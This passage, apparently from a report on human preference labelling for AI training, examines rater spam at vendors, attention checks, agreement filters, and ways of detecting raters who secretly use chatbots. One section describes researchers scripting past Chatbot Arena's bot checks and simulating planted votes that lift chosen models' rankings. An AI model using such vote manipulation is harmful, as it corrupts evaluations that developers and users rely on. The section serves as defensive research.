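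People who buy accounts may still label carefully. Several of the Kenyans claimed to be good at mathematics or science, and one remarked that poor work gets accounts suspended, so a buyer has a reason to take care. The damage to quality control is more certain. If three people share an account, two careful raters can raise its average accuracy enough to hide a third who clicks at random. If one person runs 40 accounts, their judgements look independent, but any agreement between them is that person agreeing with himself. Tests given at hiring miss both problems. A developer is more likely to notice them if it spreads its checks over the whole project and looks for sudden changes in accuracy, working hours or device.

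Closer monitoring also affects honest raters. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe in October 2026 about Outlier's identity checks and tracking. Scale AI rejects the allegations, and no regulator has found wrongdoing.

### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

The best-documented case of spam at a vendor comes from internal Scale AI documents that Inc. magazine obtained in 2025. Landymore reports Inc.'s findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Scale was supposed to staff "Bulba Experts", a programme for training Google's models, with experts in the relevant fields. ("Bulba" meant Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, according to Arnold (2025) in *AI Management*.) Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with what the documents called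 spam: "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes."

Former contractors told Inc. that many of these people got paid anyway because there were too few reviewers to catch them, and that some who were caught came back under a disguised location. A former manager of a review queue said that clients asked for raters with certain degrees, but nobody verified the degrees. The manager also recalled Scale's allocation team sending 800 spammers into the queue at once. Some memos told staff to refuse or remove contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Such bans exclude careful raters in those countries and do little to stop careless ones who use a proxy to hide their location.

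Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The two accounts are partly compatible, since Scale's memos show that it found spam, and it may well have removed much of it before delivery. The figure of 800 comes from one person's memory. An audit of the data that Google received would settle the matter, but neither side has offered one.

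Most of the "spam" listed in the documents is bad writing, which a reviewer can see. A preference label is a single click with no text to inspect, so if the same people also compared answers, their bad labels would have been harder to catch. This is plausible, but the reports don't establish that it happened.

Vendors also ban raters by mistake. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* covers a Business Insider investigation of 85 Scale documents that anyone with the link could open. The documents included lists of raters suspected of cheating and a list of others whom the company had "mistakenly banned".

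### Small shares of bad votes on a leaderboard

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (late 2024), Zhao, Rush and Goyal asked how few bad votes it takes to disturb a ranking. They used 55,000 public votes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), where unpaid visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. These votes were cast for a leaderboard, and the researchers did not train a model on them. They treated the existing votes as true, replaced a share of them with random ones to imitate apathetic visitors, and recalculated the ranking of 64 models.

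With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th and Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, while Llama-2-7b-chat, the third model tracked, stayed at 21st. With 5% random votes, however, Llama-2-13b-chat had fallen to 41st. Random votes don't favour any model, so this reversal suggests the luck of one draw among models with nearly equal scores, which makes the shifts less alarming. The three models combined also appeared in fewer than 10% of the votes.

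The researchers also considered planted votes, cast by a developer who recognises its own model's answers and always votes for them. When 10% of votes were planted, all three models rose by at least four places. A program with access to the model's own word probabilities correctly identified 91% to 100% of that model's answers and wrongly attributed 10% to 13% of the others to it. To test whether the site would stop an automated voter, the researchers submitted 100 queries by program and got past its bot checks, voting "tie" each time to avoid distorting the results.

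A saboteur at a vendor has less to gain than a developer chasing a high rank, and usually can't tell which model wrote what. The comparison still holds in one respect: 10% of votes that all leaned one way pushed every model in the same direction, whereas 10% of random votes moved them in different directions. Zhao and colleagues say they can't estimate how many visitors are apathetic.

### Attention checks and items with known answers

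An attention check for preference data is a pair that nobody who reads it could get wrong, such as a sensible reply to a question about train times next to a paragraph on gardening. An item with a known answer is harder because the rater has to think as well as read. An expert has decided in advance which response is better, for example because the other one advises keeping cooked rice for two weeks. Developers hide both kinds among ordinary pairs and count each rater's failures.

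Take a simple rule that removes a rater at the second failure. If she fails each check with probability f, she survives n checks when she fails none or exactly one:

(1 − f)ⁿ + n · f · (1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹

A rater who clicks at random fails half of all two-option checks on average. If raters are removed when they fail a second check, she has a 19% chance (6/32) of remaining after 5 checks and a 1% chance (11/1,024) after 10. A careful rater who fails 3% of checks has about a 97% chance of remaining after 10, so the rule wrongly removes about 3% of careful raters.

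Whether 3% is acceptable depends on how many clickers there are. In a pool of 1,000 raters with 150 clickers, ten checks would remove about 148 clickers and 29 careful raters. With only 20 clickers, the same rule would remove all or nearly all of them along with 34 careful raters, so most of the people removed would be careful raters.

The rule also removes more careful raters the longer it runs, because even careful people eventually fail twice. It removes 44% of them by 50 checks and about four in five by 100. This matters in projects where a few people do most of the work, like Anthropic's in 2022, since those people face the most checks. Counting failures as a share of checks avoids the problem. If the developer waits for 20 checks and removes anyone with five or more failures, a random clicker has a 0.6% chance of staying, and the rule wrongly removes about one careful rater in 4,000.

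The gentler twenty-check rule misses more raters who guess only some of the time. Someone who reads 70% of pairs and guesses the rest fails 17% of checks, and so passes the ten-check rule 47% of the time and the twenty-check rule 75% of the time. Developers who worry more about skimming than about constant random clicking need more checks per person or a stricter threshold, and have to accept more wrongful removals.

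Checks also take time to catch a random clicker. If they make up 5% of the tasks, she fails her second check after four checks on average, or about 80 tasks. The developer then has to delete her earlier labels as well as dismiss her, which it can only do if it kept a record of who gave each label.

All of these figures hold only if raters can't tell a check from a real pair. A gardening paragraph in the middle of a batch about train times is easy to spot, and regular workers learn to look for such checks. Items with known answers are harder to spot, but they test knowledge as well as attention, so a diligent rater who knows nothing about food safety might score low. And a rater who gives every pair to a chatbot will pass most easy checks.

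### Completion times and repeated pairs

Labeling time is useful because it depends on reading rather than on taste. A rater who reads 250 words a minute needs nearly two and a half minutes to read a prompt and two answers totaling 600 words, so a label that arrives after 15 seconds can't reflect a full reading. The label may still be right, since a glance is enough if one answer is in the wrong language. A fairer test therefore compares each rater's times with other people's on the same pairs and looks for someone who is fast on the close pairs as well as the obvious ones.

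Fast work doesn't show what a rater was doing instead of reading. Cox reports that reviewers on OpenAI projects treat very quick work as one sign of chatbot use, but a random clicker would also work quickly. Slow times prove little either, because a rater can leave a page open while doing something else. And if the client sets a limit shorter than the reading time, as may happen when it cuts the time per task, speed no longer distinguishes careless raters from those keeping to the limit.

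Showing raters some pairs twice catches random clicking that response times miss. Swapping the two answers the second time also catches raters who always click the one on the left. Repeated pairs don't catch saboteurs who pick the same bad answer both times, but low agreement with other raters reveals those who do this on every pair. Items with known answers can also expose saboteurs, unless they recognise the items as checks.

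### Estimating guesswork from the labels alone

All the checks so far cost money because the developer pays for labels it already knows or has already bought. Several statistical methods instead look for spam raters in the ordinary labels. One of the most widely used is MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), which Hovy and colleagues introduced in 2013.

MACE assumes that a rater reports the true answer with probability θ, her competence. With probability 1 − θ she guesses, choosing a label by a personal habit unrelated to the item, such as always picking left or picking left and right equally often. The true answers, competences and habits are all unobserved, so MACE estimates them together. It starts from provisional values, uses them to estimate which answers are probably true, updates each rater's competence according to how well her labels match those answers, and repeats until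 the estimates stop changing.

Accounting for rater competence can reverse a majority vote. Suppose one rater with a competence of 0.9 picks A, and two with a competence of 0.2 pick B. If they guess evenly between the two options, the first is right 95% of the time (0.9 plus half of 0.1) and the others 60% of the time. The probability of these three labels is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 if A is truly better, and 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 if B is. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, A is now 89% likely to be better.

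MACE needs several labels per pair, which many preference datasets don't have. It also treats every error as a guess. An honest rater who is right 84% of the time gets a competence of 0.68, the same as someone who reads 68% of the pairs and tosses a coin for the rest. A deliberate saboteur is scored as someone who only guesses. An older method, by Dawid and Skene, estimates each rater's error rates directly, so it can represent someone who is reliably wrong. The most serious problem for preference data is that MACE assumes each pair has one correct label. When two good responses differ only in style, it treats the majority's preference as correct and gives raters who disagree lower competence scores.

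### What filters do to honest dissenters

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested how serious this problem is. They looked for datasets in which many people had answered the same subjective questions and the makers had kept the responses of known spam raters. Two of the 22 datasets they considered qualified. In DICES-350, 123 people judged the safety of 350 items on a three-point scale, and the makers had marked 19 of the raters (15%) as spam. In the other, a survey on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 207 workers answered 16 questions about their experiences on a seven-point scale, and 40 of them (19%) were spam raters.

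The researchers compared MACE with two methods based on agreement. One averages each rater's Cohen's kappa with every other rater. The other, CrowdTruth, scores raters by how closely they match the other raters and the pooled answer, and penalises disagreement less on items on which raters generally disagree. A fourth method assigned scores at random. For each method, the researchers removed the lowest-scoring raters step by step and checked who they were.

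None of the methods did well. On the Mechanical Turk survey, no method ever classified raters more accurately than keeping every rater, which is correct for all 167 honest raters and so scores 81%. Removing a spam rater adds one correct decision and removing an honest rater takes one away, so at least half of those removed were honest at every cut-off. When a method had removed 40 people, the true number of spam raters, at least 20 of them were honest.

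On DICES-350, MACE and kappa did better than keeping every rater as long as they removed fewer than 10% of raters, which means they were mostly removing spam raters up to that point. CrowdTruth soon fell below that baseline. Accuracy peaked when the methods removed only the worst 2% to 4% of raters. But 4% of the 123 raters is about five people, so even the best setting left at least 14 of the 19 spam raters in place.

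The paper doesn't count how many of the honest raters removed were dissenters, but it does measure the spread of opinion, which CrowdTruth narrowed the most and MACE and kappa narrowed less. Once the methods had removed more than about 5% of raters, the average labels also drifted away from the honest raters' labels, which the filters were meant to recover.

Part of the explanation is that the methods target the wrong kind of spam. Most of the raters marked as spam had answer patterns that Fleisig and colleagues could not distinguish from honest ones. Those who stood out varied their answers unusually little, like someone who clicks "No" on every question. To confirm this, the researchers added artificial spam raters. All three methods found the ones who answered at random. The agreement-based methods failed when the artificial raters always gave the dataset's most common answer, because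 such raters agree with many people. MACE caught all of these raters in DICES-350 but missed them in the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer and the raters therefore appeared to be right.

Preference data are safer from raters who always click the same side. When the developer shuffles the answers, such a rater is right only half the time and can't pass for a competent one. A rater who always picks the longer answer without reading it can still pass, because she will score well on agreement if most other raters mildly prefer long answers.

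These results may understate how well the filters work, because the datasets' creators identified spam raters from attention checks, timing and answer patterns, and may have marked some honest people by mistake. Neither dataset consists of choices between two answers. *HelpSteer2* and *MultiPref*, two preference datasets among the 22, had no record of spam raters to test against. The 15% and 19% also can't be generalized to a vendor's workforce.

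On matters of taste, any method that scores raters by their agreement with others can mistake a minority preference for poor work. In a hypothetical pool, 70% of raters prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones, with a few random clickers among them. Every pair offers one short and one long answer, both correct. A rater who prefers short answers agrees with a randomly chosen colleague about 70% of the time, one who prefers long answers about 30%, and a random clicker 50%. A filter that removes the lowest-scoring raters first would remove everyone who prefers long answers before any of the random clickers.

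Adding enough pairs with a clear winner ranks honest raters who like long answers above the random clicker. If all honest raters agree on half of the pairs, those who like long answers match their colleagues 65% of the time, while the clicker still matches them 50% of the time. In this example, the raters who like long answers overtake the clicker once about 29% of the pairs have a clear winner. An agreement filter may therefore be tolerable on arithmetic questions and harmful on poems, even with the same raters.

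Better training does not remove the problem either. Zhao and colleagues recruited four computer science students who were keen on the subject and gave them unlimited time to judge answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students rated specific qualities, including organisation, reasoning and writing style, for four pairs of models. Of the 20 Fleiss' kappa values, 17 were below 0.12, and five of those were negative. Any filter that flags raters for disagreeing with each other would have flagged these four students, even though they were doing their best.

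Both groups of researchers recommend using additional evidence. Fleisig and colleagues suggest time spent, past acceptance rates and test questions with clear answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking raters for written reasons and comparing the overall order in which they rank the models, since people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which model is better. They say comparing rankings may work, but they did not test it. A developer could adapt this idea by mixing in answers from a much weaker model. A random clicker will prefer the stronger model on about 50% of such pairs, so if careful raters prefer it on 80%, 100 pairs are enough to see the gap.

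## Detecting raters who let a language model do the work

A rater who pastes both answers into a chatbot and submits its verdict will pass most of the checks that catch raters who click at random. The chatbot gets obvious pairs right, usually repeats its choice when a pair comes back, and often picks the same answer as a careful person. It is unclear how many raters do this, because the best-known estimates date from 2023 and are based on people who were paid to write summaries.

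### Two studies of summary writing

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk $1 each to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. They chose this task because it is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. Forty-four workers submitted 48 summaries around 1 June 2023, and 46 remained after the researchers removed duplicates.

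The researchers then trained their own classifier to tell which summaries a chatbot had written, because general-purpose detectors did badly on this material. GPTZero, for example, identified only six of ten ChatGPT summaries. The classifier's human-written examples were the 16 original abstracts and 128 summaries from a study that predated ChatGPT. Its machine-written examples were 320 summaries that ChatGPT produced when given the workers' instructions. The classifier was 99% accurate on summaries held out of training, and 97% accurate when the abstracts were held out too.

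The classifier estimated the probability that ChatGPT had written each of the 46 new summaries. This probability was above 50% for 21 summaries (46%) and above 98% for 15 (33%). The published range of 33–46% comes from using these two thresholds. Sampling error widens the range to 20–61% because there are so few summaries.

As a check on the classifier, the researchers had logged every keystroke and paste. Pasting alone is weak evidence of ChatGPT use, because workers often copied phrases from the abstract, and 41 of the 46 summaries involved some pasting. But 13 of those 41 had almost no wording in common with the abstract, so the pasted text had presumably come from somewhere else, and the classifier attributed ten of them to ChatGPT. It attributed none of the five fully typed summaries to ChatGPT, but five summaries are weak evidence that false positives are rare. A classifier that mislabeled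 one in five human-written summaries would still label all five correctly about a third of the time.

The follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, repeated the task four to six weeks later with 161 workers on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. Three methods estimated language model use at 33% to 35%. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries that involved pasting and 9% of those that didn't.

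The researchers then tried to prevent workers from using language models. They randomly assigned 720 workers to nine conditions, which combined requests not to use a language model with hurdles, such as disabling copy and paste or showing the abstract as an image. Estimated use was 27.6% with no restrictions and 15.9% with a direct request and the abstract shown as an image. A gentler request to summarise "in your own words" made almost no difference.

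Asking workers afterwards whether they had used ChatGPT was unreliable. Strict rules identified 31 workers as near-certain users, but only 11 of them admitted it. Of the 689 workers the rules did not flag, 31 said they had used it.

The hurdles also made detection harder, because pasting is a clue only when workers are able to paste. Speed stopped being a useful clue too. Workers who admitted using ChatGPT finished 22% faster overall, but the researchers found no significant time difference where hurdles were in place. The direct request also lowered quality, as workers who received it kept fewer of the abstract's important terms.

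The flagged summaries retained 40% of the key terms, compared with 31% for the human ones, so they were better by that measure. They were also much more alike. Someone who only wants good summaries may accept less variation in exchange for better quality, but a developer collecting human preferences is paying for that variation.

### Later evidence, and the gap for preference labels

More recent figures are mostly counts of researchers who have noticed the problem. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 reported seeing answers generated by a language model. This figure doesn't measure the share of answers affected, and the other 56 may have received some without noticing. Researchers with more than five years of experience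 reported generated answers more often (60%), which suggests that experience helps in noticing them. Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI on the survey itself.

The 44 relied mainly on an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, with 28 mentioning each. Fourteen noticed that different workers had sent in very similar answers, and nine had workers who volunteered that they had used a language model. Only five used automatic detectors. Most had expected the problem, but half of the ten who took no precautions said they didn't know what to do. After finding suspect answers, 57% of the 44 excluded them, while 14% left some in the data without special treatment.

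Velutharambath and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey by Zhang and others in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models to answer open-ended questions. That is close to the 2023 estimates, though it again concerns writing.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable rate for preference labels in 2025 or 2026, so a buyer who assumes that 3% or 30% of them come from a chatbot is guessing. The 2023 figures could be too high or too low for preference labels. Raters who only click have no typing to save, so they may be less tempted to use a chatbot, but reading two long answers properly still takes minutes. Using one has also become easier. The follow-up notes that ChatGPT learned to read images while the paper was still being written, which makes showing text as an image a weaker obstacle. Its researchers expected workers to start using language models on multiple-choice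 tasks soon, if they weren't already.

### Contractors removed from OpenAI projects

Cox's September 2026 report for 404 Media comes closer to commercial practice. He obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Their work includes rating and criticising ChatGPT's responses. One document forbids contractors to use AI for the work, and two of the three said that people had been removed for doing so. One said that colleagues use it "all the time" and that "tons" of the thousands of workers have been caught.

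A contractor who admitted using AI showed Cox what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the contractors worked for the vendor Mercor, which told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

The documents tell reviewers, who check other contractors' work, not to use AI detectors such as GPTZero because these tools are unreliable. Reviewers may not use AI either, including Grammarly and machine translation. They look for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots (such as many em dashes) and very fast work, and are told to judge the overall pattern rather than any single clue. They must not tell a rater why they suspect AI, since a rater who knows the signs can hide them.

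The advice about detectors fits what Veselovsky's team found. Keeping the reasons secret is understandable, but a wrongly accused rater can hardly defend herself without knowing them. Contractors also post examples in Slack channels and ask one another whether AI wrote them. One told Cox that the answer is usually yes, but without a way to check those answers, this shows only that contractors suspect AI use.

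The report is based on accounts from a few anonymous workers and some documents, and it doesn't estimate how common chatbot use is. It is good evidence that some raters on a leading developer's projects use chatbots despite a ban, and that their employers sometimes catch them. But most of the signs on the reviewers' list apply to writing, as did the "GPT-generated thought processes" in Scale AI's spam records. If a rater submits only a choice between two answers, the only remaining sign is how fast they worked.

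### Why a single choice leaves almost no trace

A classifier can analyze the vocabulary, phrasing and punctuation of a 100-word summary, but a preference label has none of these. When a person and a chatbot both pick answer A, their labels are identical.

Some developers ask raters to write a reason for each choice, as NVIDIA did for *HelpSteer2-Preference*. These reasons can help reviewers detect a rater who pastes in a chatbot's explanation, but a rater who takes only the chatbot's verdict and writes the reason herself will usually go undetected. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that reliably distinguishing human from AI-assisted text in crowdsourced answers is not yet feasible.

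He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, tested how well a language model's labels blend in with people's. Using items that several people had labelled, they replaced each person's labels in turn with the model's, recalculated the group's agreement (Krippendorff's alpha), and tested whether the changes were small enough to ignore. They were for a set of film ratings (p = 0.004), but the test was inconclusive for items from the fact-checking site PolitiFact (p = 0.155). Film ratings are more like preference labels because both depend on taste. The test measures only the group's overall agreement, so examining one person's labels more closely might still reveal that a model produced them.

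For that closer look, the developer would compare all of a rater's labels with a model's. If she matches GPT-4 on 98 of 100 pairs and her colleagues match it on about 75, she may have used it to choose her labels. But the developer has to guess which chatbot she used, and the same chatbot can give different answers when asked again. A skilled rater will also often match a good model. On arithmetic questions, a 98% match may only mean that both were right.

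### Scoring raters after accounting for a model's labels

In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) developed a score for detecting raters who let a language model do the work. It measures how much a rater's choices have in common with other people's choices beyond what a language model could have supplied.

The developer has a model label the same pairs, then groups the pairs by whether the model picked answer A or answer B. Within each group, the method calculates how often a rater and a colleague give the same label to the same pair, and subtracts how often the rater's label on one pair matches the colleague's label on a different pair. It then combines the two groups' results, weighting each by how often the model gave that verdict.

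A rater who copies the model picks A for every pair in the first group. A colleague's labels therefore match hers as often on different pairs as on the same pair, so subtracting one match rate from the other gives her a score of zero. A rater who reads the answers will sometimes pick B in this group because the model got a pair wrong. Colleagues who also read the answers will tend to pick B on the same pair, and this shared disagreement with the model gives her a positive score.

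The table compares four raters with a colleague who reads the answers. The comparison assumes that every pair has a correct choice, that people make it 84% of the time and models 80%, and that all of them make mistakes independently.

| Rater | Matches the colleague on the same pair | Matches the colleague across different pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and judges | 73% | 58% | 15 points |
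| Copies the model that the developer used | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Copies a model with unrelated mistakes | 70% | 57% | 13 points |

Plain agreement barely separates the honest rater (73%) from the copiers (70%). The adjusted score identifies the rater who copied the developer's model, but it is little help in detecting the one who copied an unrelated model. Real models share some of their mistakes, so a rater who copies a chatbot other than the developer's should usually score between 0 and 13.

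Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three sets of judgements about offensive comments and one preference dataset of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers. Two ordinary raters and two experts labelled each pair on a five-point scale. There is no record of which real raters cheated, so the researchers simulated cheaters by replacing the labels of randomly chosen raters. Some cheaters copied GPT-4 on every pair, some labelled at random, and some gave the dataset's most common label nine times out of ten. Each kind made up between 0% and 20% of the pool.

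The researchers compared methods by AUC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen original rater above a randomly chosen cheater. Random guessing would score 0.5. On the preference data, their method averaged 0.85, while four others, including plain agreement and the Dawid-Skene method, averaged between 0.65 and 0.70. The gap widened in the worst tenth of trials, where the other methods fell to 0.45 or below, meaning they ranked cheaters above original raters more often than not. The new method scored 0.77 at the same point.

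An AUC of 0.85 is still a weak basis for dismissing raters. If the scores of honest raters and cheaters follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that removes 5% of honest raters catches about 43% of cheaters. In a pool of 1,000 raters, 150 of them cheaters, this cut-off would remove about 64 cheaters and 43 honest raters. Some original raters in the experiment scored below the average cheater, but they may have had harder pairs or been real cheaters.

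The experiment also favoured the method, because the developer's labels and the copied labels both came from GPT-4. When Zhang and colleagues took the two sets of labels from different models, the copied labels were often still clearly related to the human ones, as in the last row of the table. They suggest calculating the score once for each model that raters might plausibly use and keeping the lowest result. They found that older methods work well when cheaters are few or each uses a different model, because such cheaters already stand out from the other raters.

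### What the method has to assume

The main assumption is that human raters' labels have something in common that the model's labels lack. After the developer adjusts for its own model's labels, the labels of two people who read the answers must still be more closely related than those of a copier and a person, or of two copiers. In tests with five language models, this generally held when the developer used the same model as the copiers. Before the adjustment, GPT-4's labels were more closely related to the human labels than one expert's labels were to another's. The adjustment reversed that order.

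The method also assumes that raters cheat in simple ways, such as copying the model on some or all pairs without forming a view. Its creators tested the conditions that would protect it against every form of cheating and found that real data don't meet them. They regard more complicated strategies as impractical and closer to malice than to laziness, but this seems too hasty. A rater who reads both answers, leans towards A and then chooses B because the chatbot prefers it is mixing her judgement with the model's, which is neither difficult nor malicious.

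A third requirement is that the developer wants human judgement as the standard. If models are better than people at the task, the agreement that remains after the adjustment may reflect mistakes that people share. For example, if most raters accept a confident wrong answer and the model doesn't, those raters would earn credit for agreeing with one another, and a rater who rejected the answer would score lower. The method is therefore better suited to questions of taste than to medical or mathematical prompts, where a language model may well be more accurate than people.

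Like MACE, the method needs several labels on each pair and a record of who gave them. The developer can save some money by having the model label only part of the data. In nearly all of the tests, the score performed better with model labels on half the questions than with none.

### Higher agreement without higher accuracy

Raters who secretly consult the same model also distort the figure that buyers look at first. Suppose 30% of raters copy one model, which gives everyone the same verdict on a given pair, and every other pairing of raters agrees 73% of the time. Two randomly chosen raters are both copiers 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), and then they always agree. Overall agreement is therefore

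0.09 × 1 + 0.91 × 0.73 = 0.754

or about 75%. If the people and the model are each right 84% of the time, the labels are exactly as accurate as they would be without any copying. The extra two points come entirely from copiers agreeing with one another. If half the raters copied the model, agreement would reach 80%, and the vendor could present that as an improvement.

The copiers would look like the best raters in the pool. Each would match a random colleague about 81% of the time, while an honest rater would do so 73% of the time. A vendor that promotes raters with high agreement scores and drops those with low ones would gradually replace its honest raters with copiers.

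Copying can also lower accuracy with little effect on agreement. Suppose the model is right only 70% of the time. The pool's average accuracy then falls from 84% to 80%, but agreement falls only from 73% to just under 72%. A developer who tracked only agreement would probably attribute that drop to chance.

Collecting more labels per pair is the usual remedy for mistakes, and it works if there are few enough copiers. In the earlier case where everyone, including the model, is right 84% of the time, a pair that the model gets wrong is also labeled wrong by every copier, while 84% of the other raters get it right. With up to about 40% copiers, right answers still outnumber wrong ones on average, and a large enough panel will usually correct the model. With more copiers than that, most labels are wrong on average, and adding labels makes the wrong answer look more certain.

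The developer has also paid the price of a human label for one produced by a model. A developer that knowingly buys model labels can choose the model, write the instructions and allow for known biases, but it cannot do any of this when a rater uses a model in secret.

### How strongly visible suggestions pull raters

These calculations assume that raters copy a model's answers outright. Raters who read the material can also move towards a model's answer if they see it first. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this with 410 crowdworkers, who tagged excerpts from recorded community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. In the main experiment, five people tagged each of 200 excerpts from New York. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw tags proposed by GPT-4, which appeared as plain text,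 as text labelled as AI-generated, or already highlighted on the form.

Without suggestions, the share of GPT-4's tags that a majority of the five raters chose was 40%. With suggestions, it was 81% to 87%, depending on how the form presented them. The share that all five raters chose was 8% without suggestions and 38% when the form highlighted the tags in advance. Telling raters that the suggestions came from AI did not make them noticeably less likely to accept them.

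Raters took no less time with suggestions than without, although those who saw suggestions also had to answer an extra question about them. They failed about as many comprehension checks and felt more confident in their work. A developer that relied on attention checks and completion times would therefore not have noticed a problem.

The shift changed what the data appeared to show. Unaided raters gave four excerpts the tag for people who based their vaccine decisions on data, while raters who saw GPT-4's suggestions gave it to 19. GPT-4 also looked better at the task when the assisted labels served as the answer key. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its tags that were correct with the share of correct tags it found, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale of 0 to 1. Schroeder and colleagues warn that giving several raters the same suggestions naturally raises inter-rater agreement.

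The experiment does not show that the assisted labels were worse. A rater considering 20 possible tags may overlook one, and a suggestion can remind her of it. Tagging also differs from choosing between two answers, and these raters were given the suggestions, whereas a rater who secretly opens a chatbot has sought its opinion. She would probably follow it more closely, though this experiment can't confirm that.

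### Permitted help and concealed help

Some developers deliberately give raters language models, and there is evidence that this can improve preference data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Skywork AI built a large preference dataset from public sources and had people verify part of it. Raters could use search engines and language models, but the rules strictly prohibited full reliance on a model for the label, and raters made the final judgement themselves. They had to use a search engine when a prompt depended on facts, and they had to have a language model run and check the code when a prompt involved it.

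To test how much the help mattered, the company had the same raters work on three comparable sets of pairs, using a different method for each. It then trained a reward model on each resulting dataset and compared the models' average benchmark scores with the starting model's 71.0.

| What the raters had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers only | 71.4 | +0.4 |
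| Also notes written by a language model on the type of task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

In a separate comparison, letting language models filter the pairs without human guidance raised the score by only 0.1. People who had only the text also added little, while people with tools added a good deal.

The difference between +0.4 and +1.1 may be noise, because the three sets of pairs already differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone worked on them. The jump to +3.2 is too large to explain that way, but it comes from a single round of the developer's own process. The test also doesn't separate the effect of the language models from that of the search engines, so looking facts up may account for much of the jump. In all three versions, language models used the human labels as examples to label more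 pairs, which could have magnified any difference between the versions. Several of the benchmarks reward picking the correct answer, so they would show the benefit of checking facts and code but would be a poor guide to whether raters' tastes had become more alike.

These results are compatible with those of Schroeder and colleagues. Skywork's raters used models largely to check facts about the answers, such as whether code runs, and then had to decide for themselves. The crowdworkers in New York's tagging task saw the model's proposed answer before giving their own. Raters who see a model's opinion about which answer is better can copy it, and if they all see the same opinion, their labels are no longer independent.

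The follow-up to the Mechanical Turk study likewise cautions against treating all use of language models as cheating. Whether the developer knows about the help matters as much as the kind of help. A developer who knows can record which model each rater used and on which pairs. It can also withhold the model on a random share of pairs, as Schroeder and colleagues did with their unaided group, and measure how much the model changes the labels. If raters conceal the help, the developer has no such record and can't tell from the data whether a rater used a chatbot sensibly, to check a date or a line of code, or copied its verdict every time.

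## Testing whether raters prefer confident wrong answers

Raters who read both answers and judge them without a chatbot's help can still choose the wrong one because it sounds more confident. They pass attention checks, make the same choice when asked again, and agree with other raters who make the same mistake. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested for this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They varied the tone of chatbot answers, asked crowdworkers to find the errors, and compared the results with their own.

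### What lowers an overall score

In their first experiment, which didn't involve tone, crowdworkers on Prolific judged 900 texts. The texts, most of them written by language models, summarised news articles, described products or explained how to do something. One group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, such as repetition, refusal or a false statement.

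The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors lowered it much less, as did inconsistencies with the prompt, such as a summary that changes a figure from the article. The researchers told the error-marking group to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google but didn't tell the scoring group to, so the scorers may have missed the factual errors rather than not cared about them.

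Most raters were paying attention. When a pair included an answer to a different prompt, raters scored it below the other answer more than 97% of the time. But they only had to notice that the text was about the wrong subject. Their pay suggests that they did little checking. They earned 30p for scoring a pair and 60p for marking its errors, and median earnings were over £13 an hour. At that rate, scoring a pair took less than 85 seconds and marking its errors took less than three minutes.

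Raters also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, although a correct recipe is still correct when it appears under a question about something else. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an early impression of an answer, which then affects how they judge each error. If so, a confident tone could lead raters to overlook an error by making a good first impression.

Raters may also notice an error and forgive it. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) compared people's verdicts on whether a whole summary was faithful to its source with language models' verdicts on each sentence. The human verdicts followed the average of the sentence verdicts more closely than the rule that one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. A manual check confirmed that many summaries labelled faithful contained real errors. A rater who judges a long answer this way may give it a high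 score despite one dangerous sentence, regardless of tone.

### The same prompts in different tones

For the second experiment, Hosking's team added instructions to the prompts. The assertive one read: "Respond authoritatively, assertively and persuasively, as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic." Another asked for a cautious, uncertain reply, and two more asked for simple or complex language. Five language models wrote 1,500 answers in total, some without an added instruction. Raters did not see the instructions.

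One group of raters gave overall scores, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. Separating the groups was sensible because the first experiment had shown that when people mark errors before scoring an answer, their overall scores track those errors more closely.

A change of tone might also change how many errors an answer really contains, so the researchers checked 300 answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers with an error, excluding refusals.

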